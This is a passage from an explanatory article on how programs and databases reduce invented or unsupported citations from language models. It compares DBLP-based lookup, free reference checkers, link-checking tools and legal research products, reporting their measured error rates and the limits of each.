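The user writes an informal reference such as "Devlin paper from 2018". The model searches DBLP, picks a record from the results and passes its key to a program. The program fetches the entry for that key directly from DBLP and adds it to a collection. When the model has finished, the program writes the whole collection to a file and returns only the file's location to the model. If the key doesn't exist, the program reports an error and the model can try again.

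Szeider tested this three times on 104 deliberately vague citations, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. For comparison, Szeider also tested the model with web search alone, and with the DBLP search but letting it write the entries itself.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the entry | DBLP, program copies the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, all details correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
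| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details missing | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Authors missing | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Details false | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes changed an unfamiliar name into a more common one, such as "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". Access to DBLP was enough to stop this, even when the model wrote the entry itself. In this test, copying the entry instead only made it more complete, because the model left out identifiers or page numbers in more than a third of the entries it wrote. But only copying rules out false details by design. Even with no errors in about 300 entries, the true error rate for entries the model writes could still be around 1%, several times the one in 600 that a list of 30 references would need.

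Copying did not reduce the number of wrong papers, where the reference is correct but the user wanted a different paper. Szeider attributes these errors to the vague requests, such as "Chaki ieee25", which can match several records. He expects fewer of them when the model can ask the user which paper they meant.

### Looking up finished references

Many deployers have to check text that a model has already written freely. A checking program first finds each reference and separates the title from the authors, journal and year. It then searches one or more databases for the title and determines whether any result matches closely enough.

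*HalluCiteChecker* (2026) describes a common way of matching titles. The tool counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, scales the count by length to get a similarity between 0 and 1, and accepts a match at 0.9 or higher. Suppose a database contains a paper called "Sleep loss and working memory in day-shift nurses". The invented title from earlier has "night" instead of "day", a difference of five changes in a title of 51 characters. On the usual formula the similarity is 1 − 5/51, or 0.902, so the tool would accept the invented paper. It would also reject a real paper cited without its long subtitle.

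Failing to find a title is also weak evidence that nobody published it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a large study of references in research papers, matched 95.1% of them at first. Manual checks showed that most of the wrongly unmatched references were non-academic sources or had titles the software had parsed badly. Better parsing reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. *Testing Our Foundations* found 239 titles with no match in its database and treated them only as possible hallucinations. The researchers called a reference hallucinated only after repeated manual searches had failed and some of its details were demonstrably false.

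Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free checkers on 104 references, of which 33 were faulty and 71 were sound. RefChecker caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones.

To see what these rates would mean in use, suppose a model writes 1,000 references, 100 of them invented, and a program deletes everything the checker flags:

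| Checker | Invented references that remain | Real references deleted | Invented share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 3 | 456 | 0.7% |
| CheckIfExist | 6 | 431 | 1.3% |
| Hallucinator | 12 | 355 | 2.2% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 45 | 254 | 6.6% |
| HalRef | 27 | 672 | 10.7% |

With RefChecker, nearly one in five lists of 30 references would still contain an invented one, and the program would have deleted half of the real references. HalRef would raise the share of invented references slightly above the original 10%, because it deletes real references at a marginally higher rate than invented ones.

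These figures are rough. The test set came from three documents, and its faulty references included both invented works and real works with a wrong journal or identifier. One miss in 33 is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 16%. Badalova and Mayr advise using the tools for a first screening and checking the flagged references by hand.

Invented references built around real details are harder to catch. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) ran its checker on 100 citations known to be fabricated. It marked 66 as probably hallucinated and 28 as partial matches. It missed the other six, which combined several kinds of false detail.

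### Giving the model the results

A system can tell the model about a bad reference instead of deleting it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried this with web links. They first tested links cited by models that could search the web. Between 5% and 18% did not load, depending on the model. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed.

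Some models made up links even when they searched the web. Every dead link from four of OpenAI's search models was missing from the archive, which suggests that the models made up these addresses rather than taking them from search results. Agents that write long research reports invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search models.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that checks whether a link loads and whether the archive has a copy. The models answered 435 questions and could check and replace their links before finishing.

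| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after | Dead links in the paper's breakdown of results | Links the tool could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The paper doesn't explain why its "after" rates differ from its breakdown. The unclassified links are a bigger problem. Many sites block automated visitors, and when Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that held for each model, roughly 2% to 5% of links would be dead. The tool clearly helped, but the claim that it brought every model below 1% dead links is doubtful.

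The result also depended on the model. GPT-5-nano, a small model, called the tool and then proposed the same bad links again, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. A program that deleted every link the tool rejected would have prevented this. Even a link that loads may lead to a page that has nothing to do with the claim.

### Search tools that still cite badly

Legal research companies advertised search as the solution to invented cases, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that promise by putting just over 200 questions to three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and grading the answers by hand. Their study is the source of the 17% to 33% range for legal tools. The best product, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of the questions accurately.

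Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, so the range is not a rate of invented cases. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case that another judge had decided. The citation met LexisNexis's standard because the link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also meet that standard.

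The products have changed since 2024, but independent tests have not kept up. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cites the old range for commercial tools, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes quickly.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested models as checkers by planting errors in excerpts from old court briefs. The models had access to web search and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Half of the excerpts contained a planted error. Errors are probably rarer in ordinary filings, so a larger share of the flags there would be false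 alarms.

All but the smallest model in the main comparison caught more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and of the citations whose case name did not match. No model reliably caught wrong page numbers, partly because the official page numbers for many cases are available only in paid databases. GPT-5 did best, finding 52.8% of them.

Gaps in the free database also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a direct lookup in CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 searched elsewhere before deciding and flagged 25.0%.

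### What a lookup cannot decide

A program can check several things about a citation by comparing data. With the right records, it can tell whether the work exists and whether the authors, year and page range match. With the full text, it can also tell whether a quotation appears there word for word. In law, it can use a database to tell whether a higher court has overturned a decision.

Whether a work supports a claim depends on what both of them mean. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is not enough to make a legal claim reliable, because the cited authority must also justify that particular statement, in the right jurisdiction and at the right date. A program can look up the court and the date, but a person or a model has to read the decision to see what it justifies.

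Systems did much worse in 2026 measurements of whether citations support their claims than in measurements of whether the cited works exist. In OpenBioRQ, for example, almost every cited work existed, but fewer than half of the citations fully supported their claims. Rao and colleagues report that the best system in DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of research agents, scored 65% for citation quality. They don't define that score, so it may cover more than support. They also warn that tests of support overestimate reliability if they assume that every cited page exists.

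A developer can have another model judge whether each citation supports its claim, but the judge's mistakes limit how reliable the result is. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 system, SemanticCite, that classifies support with 84% accuracy. Suppose 15% of a model's citations fail to support their claims, and a judge is right 84% of the time about good and bad citations alike. After the judge's rejections are removed, about 3% of the remaining citations are still bad, and a list of 30 has roughly a 63% chance of containing at least one bad citation.

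### Whether the system or the model obeys

When Xu and Bouyarmane added the mask to Qwen3-1.7B, all its answers became valid, but its weights stayed the same. One could equally say that the model and the mask together now obey the rule, or that the model still breaks it and the mask keeps the violations out of the output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) takes the second view of its own method, which guarantees limits on what the decoder can output but does not change the model's preferences.

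For someone who only reads the finished text, the first description is often good enough. People also rely heavily on databases to get references right, and nobody objects to that.

The second description better predicts what happens where the check doesn't apply. The same model may invent a source in the paragraph above the reference list, or in another company's product that has no check. It also explains why invented references can turn into real but irrelevant ones. A model that would have made up a paper on nurses has to choose one from the list instead, and it may choose the zebrafish paper. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to notice.

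How well the first description fits also depends on the check. With a mask or a program that copies records, the system does obey the rule that every listed reference must exist, provided the catalogue is sound. With a lookup afterwards, it is more accurate to say that the program catches most of the errors, given the miss rates that Badalova and Mayr found. When the model decides what to do with the results, as in the experiment with links, whether those errors are caught also depends on the model.

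The same approach works for any rule that a program can test by comparing or counting, and fails for rules that require judgment.

| Rule | What a program can check | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Use at most 400 words | The number of words | Nothing |
| Cite only works in this catalogue | The identifier against the list | Whether the work is relevant |
| Give correct details | Each field against the record | Errors in the record itself |
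| Quote exactly | The quotation against the full text | Whether the quotation is misleading out of context |
| Do not invent sources of any kind | Works that some database lists | Whether an unlisted report or web page is real |
| Cite only works that support the claim | Whether the work exists | Whether it supports the claim |
| Do not leave out important contrary evidence | Whether a named work is missing | Which works are important |

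The rule "do not invent sources" can be only partly checked, and how far depends on how complete the catalogue is. In the United States, a court decision missing from the free database may still be real. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, whose coverage of decisions after 2001 is generally complete. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that considered "a simple search on CanLII" enough to check whether a case exists.
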